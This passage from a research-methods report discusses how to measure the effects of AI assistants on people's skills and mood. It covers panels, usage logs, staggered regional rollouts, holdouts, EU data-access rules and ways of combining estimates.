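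Researchers then need a panel, a fixed group of people who take the same kind of unaided test repeatedly. If σ is the standard deviation of scores and r is the correlation between a person's scores in two rounds, following the same n people gives the average change a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/n, while testing a new sample each time gives 2σ²/n. With r at 0.8, the panel needs a fifth as many people. Detecting a change of 0.05 SD would take about 1,250 people per round instead of 6,300, if sampling were the only source of error.

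Panel members also get older, get used to the test and drop out. Testing a new sample of people at the panel's original age in each round shows how much of a change comes from age and practice. Drop-out is harder to deal with, because the people who have lost the most skill may be the least willing to take another test. Having a supervisor in the room prevents the AI-written answers that contaminate online surveys.

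### Why logs need a denominator

The Chinese survey showed that people don't reliably remember when they started using an assistant, so researchers also need logs, a service's records of each conversation. But logs cover only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

Suppose a company finds signs of severe distress in the messages of 2% of its 1 million users in a country, and a year later finds them for 1.5% of its 4 million users. The number of users showing these signs has tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000, while their share has fallen by a quarter. Neither figure shows whether distress in the country has risen, because the logs contain nothing about people who don't use the service, or about the new users before they joined.

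Usage logs leave out people without an account. Researchers can include them by linking the logs to a panel drawn at random from the population, with members' permission, and recording zero use for anyone without an account. They still have to ask panel members about assistants that the logs don't cover, such as AI summaries in search, and people who refuse to share their records may use assistants differently from those who agree.

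A count of messages is also a crude measure of exposure. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) gives the example of two people who each use an AI ten times, one to polish their language and the other to generate their core argument. The paper is purely theoretical, but the trials described earlier also suggest that whether people hand over the work matters more than how much they use AI. Researchers should record what people ask for as well as how often they ask.

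### Releasing a feature in random order

The most useful thing a company or government can do is to release a feature to some regions before others, in random order. In a stepped-wedge design, every region gets the feature eventually, and researchers test people in all the regions at every step. The table assumes that a new group of regions gets the feature every six months, just after a test, and shows how long each group has had access at each test.

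| Months of access at the test in: | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

This is difference-in-differences with start dates that neither the residents nor the company chose. It recovers β plus the part of the shared effect γ that stays within a region. Randomisation also allows the placebo test to produce much smaller p-values. With Italy's ban, the p-value could not go below 0.25, but 20 regions can be divided into four ordered groups of five in over 11 billion ways.

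How small an effect the design can detect depends mainly on the number of regions. Suppose each region's average strays from its usual path by s = 0.05 SD at each test, independently of the other regions and tests. Testing only about 1,100 pupils per region accounts for 0.03 of this, and real local changes account for 0.04 (the squares add up). With m regions in each group, comparing the change in Group 1 with the change in Group 4 at month 18 gives

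minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4s²/m) = 5.6s/√m.

If the effect appears immediately and then stays the same, researchers can use every group and every test, and the smallest detectable effect falls to 2.8s/√(1.5m).

| Regions | Effect that appears at once | Effect that builds up, measured at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.051 SD | 0.125 SD |
| 40 | 0.036 SD | 0.089 SD |
| 80 | 0.026 SD | 0.063 SD |
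| 160 | 0.018 SD | 0.044 SD |

In the earlier example of a slow loss, universal use lowers maths scores steadily, by 0.2 SD over three years. After 18 months the loss would be 0.10 SD. If 80% of pupils use the feature where it is available and 30% use a rival product where it isn't, the difference between regions would be half that, 0.05 SD. Detecting it would take about 125 regions, or about 80 if researchers tested so many pupils that local changes were the only remaining source of noise. With steps one month apart, Group 4 would wait only three months longer than Group 1, and the difference would be 0.008 SD, too small for any of these designs to detect.

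Few countries have 125 regions that a company could treat separately, but most have thousands of schools. Using schools makes a study of this size practical, but it would miss any shared effect that spreads between schools. Local changes that accumulate from test to test, as a recession might, would raise the number of regions or schools needed.

### Small groups without the feature

Companies can also withhold a feature from a small random group, known as a holdout, for a year or more. This costs much less than delaying the release in whole regions, but it estimates only β, because people in the holdout live among people who have the feature.

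The company doesn't measure skill or mood, so even an enormous holdout provides little information about them. Researchers have to invite people inside and outside the holdout to take a test. If 2,000 from each group accept, the minimum detectable effect is 0.09 standard deviations. The result could be biased if the people who accept differ between the groups.

Combining a holdout with a stepped release separates the effect of having a feature (β) from the effect of other people having it (γ), much as vaccine trials do. Suppose a feature switches on automatically for 95% of people in the early regions, β is −2 and γ is −5. Compared with people in regions still waiting, people with the feature will score 6.75 points lower and held-out people in the early regions will score 4.75 points lower. The difference between those two groups is β, or −2. The held-out people's change of −4.75 is γX̄,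 where X̄ is the share of people with the feature, so dividing it by 0.95 gives γ.

### New versions and new rules

A model update usually reaches everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. A company could create one by keeping randomly chosen accounts or regions on the old version for some months. If it won't, researchers can at least keep a dated record of changes in models, safety filters and usage rules, and measure outcomes often enough to see whether they change around those dates.

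Staggered timing can be useful even when nobody planned it, as a rule change at one Chinese company shows. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied the company, a medical device maker that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an internal assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly failed. In July, headquarters cut the quota to 100, but announced this in a memo that some branches treated as only a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

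Gong and colleagues compared 42 branches before and after they switched to a lower quota, and found that it cut use by 29 queries per person a month, or 30%. Of those 29 queries, 26 were repeated or off-task. Other work queries fell by about 3, with an interval from a fall of 12 to a rise of 6. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the about 500 salespeople whose results the company recorded.

The evidence about queries is strong. People's monthly totals clustered around 200 until their own branch switched, and then around 100, which also suggests that news of the change did not spread much between branches. The sales result is weaker because it comes from only eight branches and the order in which they switched wasn't random. A branch that acts promptly on a memo may also be getting better at other things. Gong and colleagues found that earlier AI use and staff characteristics didn't predict when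 a branch switched, but they couldn't check everything. Headquarters could easily have removed this doubt by drawing lots to decide the order.

The quota also shows how message counts can mislead. A researcher looking for lost skills who saw only the totals would think exposure had fallen by 30%, even though useful work with the assistant had hardly changed. Finding no change in skill would then be very weak evidence that the assistant doesn't affect skills.

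Before a feature reaches its first region, researchers should publish their analysis plan, including the main outcome, the comparison, how they will handle drop-out and the smallest effect they expect to detect. This stops them from picking a baseline to suit the results. The plan should also commit them to publishing whatever they find, which is especially important when a company supplies the data.

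### Withholding a useful tool

Planned delays can keep a useful tool from people who want it. This is less of a concern when the company would have staggered the release anyway, as Facebook did with its colleges, because choosing the order at random changes only who waits. If nobody knows whether a feature does more good than harm, the people who wait may turn out to be better off.

An 18-month delay would be hard to defend for a feature that probably saves lives, such as better detection of suicidal messages. For such features, researchers could use shorter rollout steps, outcomes that appear quickly, and a preset rule for ending the delay once the benefit is clear. An independent ethics board would also have to agree to the plan, because researchers can't get consent from every person in a region.

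Cost is a more practical obstacle. Under the schedule above, the average region waits nine months, so the company loses nine months of the feature's income. A two-year holdout of 1% costs about as much as delaying the feature for everyone by a week. Companies may therefore agree to holdouts voluntarily but are unlikely to accept long regional delays unless a government requires or pays for them.

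Some people in waiting regions will use rival products, as 30% did in the example. This reduces the difference in use between regions, and halving that difference quadruples the number of regions needed. The study then measures only what one feature adds in a country that already has assistants, so it could find no effect even if assistants as a whole are harmful.

### Getting data from the companies

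Companies hold most of the logs and run their own experiments. European law has begun to give outside researchers a right to request this data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The new duties apply from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

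Article 40(4) of the law lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to public health, minors and mental well-being. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. Depression fits the list of risks easily, but researchers studying lost maths skills would have to argue that the list covers them, perhaps as a risk to minors.

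It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these rights cover. The Commission based the designation on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get records of searches but not of the conversations that matter most for mental health.

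Researchers' access to platform data has been very slow. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May, all still under assessment (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and heard in February that it had failed five of seven conditions (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). The regulator wanted more proof of the team's status, independence from commercial interests and data security.

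Nobody had succeeded by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, whose keynote Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it has sent a request asking how many people still visit websites after a search.

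Weller also said that researchers had asked for data from companies' A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. This data would be especially valuable because the companies have already randomised the users. But the tests would still measure only β, and Article 40 doesn't let researchers decide the order in which a company releases features.

Outside this law, much of the data companies share comes as totals, such as Microsoft's estimates of AI use by county and Anthropic's by state. These show where people use assistants but not how the users fare. Some researchers get more detailed data by working for the company, as most of the team behind the ALEKS maths study did. Employers and schools that run their own assistants are another source, since they can keep the logs and may already have performance records. Gong and colleagues could read every query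 because the device maker had stored them.

### Assistants and users change each other

Unlike a drug during a trial, an assistant changes over time, and so does the way people use it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that a better model can look worse as a result. In Li's invented example, 100 people ask an old model for a routine email and another 100 ask a new one. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are usually excellent, while the old one's are only adequate. People who get an excellent draft then trust the model with something harder, such as a delicate message to their team.

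| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests: routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Usable drafts, second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both tasks, but its success rate on second requests is 11 points lower because those requests are harder. On the old model's mix of requests, it would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 points more than the old model. The harder mix lowers its success rate by 15.6 points. An A/B test measures the 11-point drop, while replaying the old requests to both models measures the 4.4-point gain.

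The same thing could happen with distress. If a new version responds more kindly, people may tell it about worse problems, and the logs will show more distress even if nobody feels worse. Measuring mood in a panel avoids this mistake. To measure the effect on a population, researchers should let people change what they ask, as they will in real life, but also report results by type of request to show where a change came from.

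Adaptation also takes time. Li points out that people who learned not to ask the old model for something may not notice that the new one can do it, so a short experiment can miss a benefit. It could miss a harm for the same reason. Longer conversations don't always make an estimate more precise. In Li's simplified model, the estimate becomes noisier with every turn if users and the assistant respond strongly enough to each other, because small early differences grow.

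In a stepped-wedge study, the assistant may change between the first group's release and the last group's. Group 4 would then spend its first six months with a different product than Group 1 did. Researchers could ask the company to freeze the version, but that becomes less realistic the longer the study lasts. Otherwise, they should record the version and treat the result as the effect of access to whatever the company was offering at the time.

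### Accounts that aren't people

Researchers who measure mood or opinion from social media may also be measuring AI programs that post like people. Removing every account that looks automated would exclude some real people and keep the most convincing programs. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes keeping all the accounts and giving each a probability of being human.

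Suppose a platform gives a random half of its accounts a new feature that lowers people's scores on a mood measure by 2 points and raises AI accounts' scores by 6. In a group where 90% of accounts are human, the feature will seem to lower scores by 1.2 points. In a group where 60% are human, it will seem to raise them by 1.2. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect across them is zero. But a line through the two results, extended to 100% human, correctly gives a loss of 2 points.

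This simplified version is Goodman's regression again and needs the same kind of assumption. People in the 60% group must respond to the feature as people in the 90% group do, and they may not if they post unusually often or have an assistant write their posts. The probabilities must also be accurate. If the "90%" group is really 80% human, the line gives a loss of only 0.9 points.

The full method also allows accounts to influence one another over time, so it estimates how people would fare if every account had the feature, compared with none. Overman and colleagues recovered the right answer on a simulated platform, but language models played both the humans and the AI accounts, and no one has yet shown that the method works on real people. Researchers who can recruit a panel in person don't need it.

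### Combining methods whose errors differ

Even a well-prepared study will have some bias, so researchers should plan several studies whose errors are likely to differ. The table lists what each method recovers when its assumptions hold.

| Method | Recovers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| User comparison | β | People choose whether to use assistants; either direction |
| Short individual trial | β | Heavier use than in daily life exaggerates effects; short length hides slow ones |
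| Long-term holdout | β | Access elsewhere shrinks the effect |
| Start dates | β | Something else, such as a new phone, arrives at the same time; either direction |
| Regional or stepped release | β + local part of γ | Spillover and access elsewhere shrink the effect |
| Pre-diffusion baseline | β + γ | Includes everything else that changed; either direction |
| Control outcome | β + γ, minus any effect on both outcomes | Shrinks as assistants start to affect the control |
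| Area averages | β + local part of γ | Educated places use more AI, which hides harm to test scores |

Before seeing any results, researchers should write down which way they expect each method to err, and why. They should then convert the results to a common measure, such as the effect of universal use on scores on a test taken without AI, and look for two methods that estimate nearly the same effect but are expected to err in opposite directions.

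In the invented country, for example, the true effect is −7 points. Extending the old trend gave −9.5, because phones had also lowered scores. The regional comparison gave −5, because shared textbooks had spread some of the harm across the border. A researcher who correctly guessed the direction of both errors would conclude that the effect was between −9.5 and −5, before allowing for chance. If the estimate of β from a holdout were −2, γ would be between −7.5 and −3.

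The researcher can then test that conclusion with a control outcome. A result of −7 after subtracting graph problems would support the range. A result of −3.5 would mean at least one assumption was wrong, and the researcher could check whether chatbots had learned to solve graph problems. Averaging all three results would only hide the disagreement.

The range also depends on guessing the directions correctly. If a phone ban had *raised* scores by 3 points instead, extending the old trend would have given about −3, and the true effect would have been outside the range. Researchers should therefore measure the other likely causes, such as phone use and absence from school, in the same panel. They should also not rely on one exam for every method, because a change in how examiners mark it could shift several estimates in the same direction.
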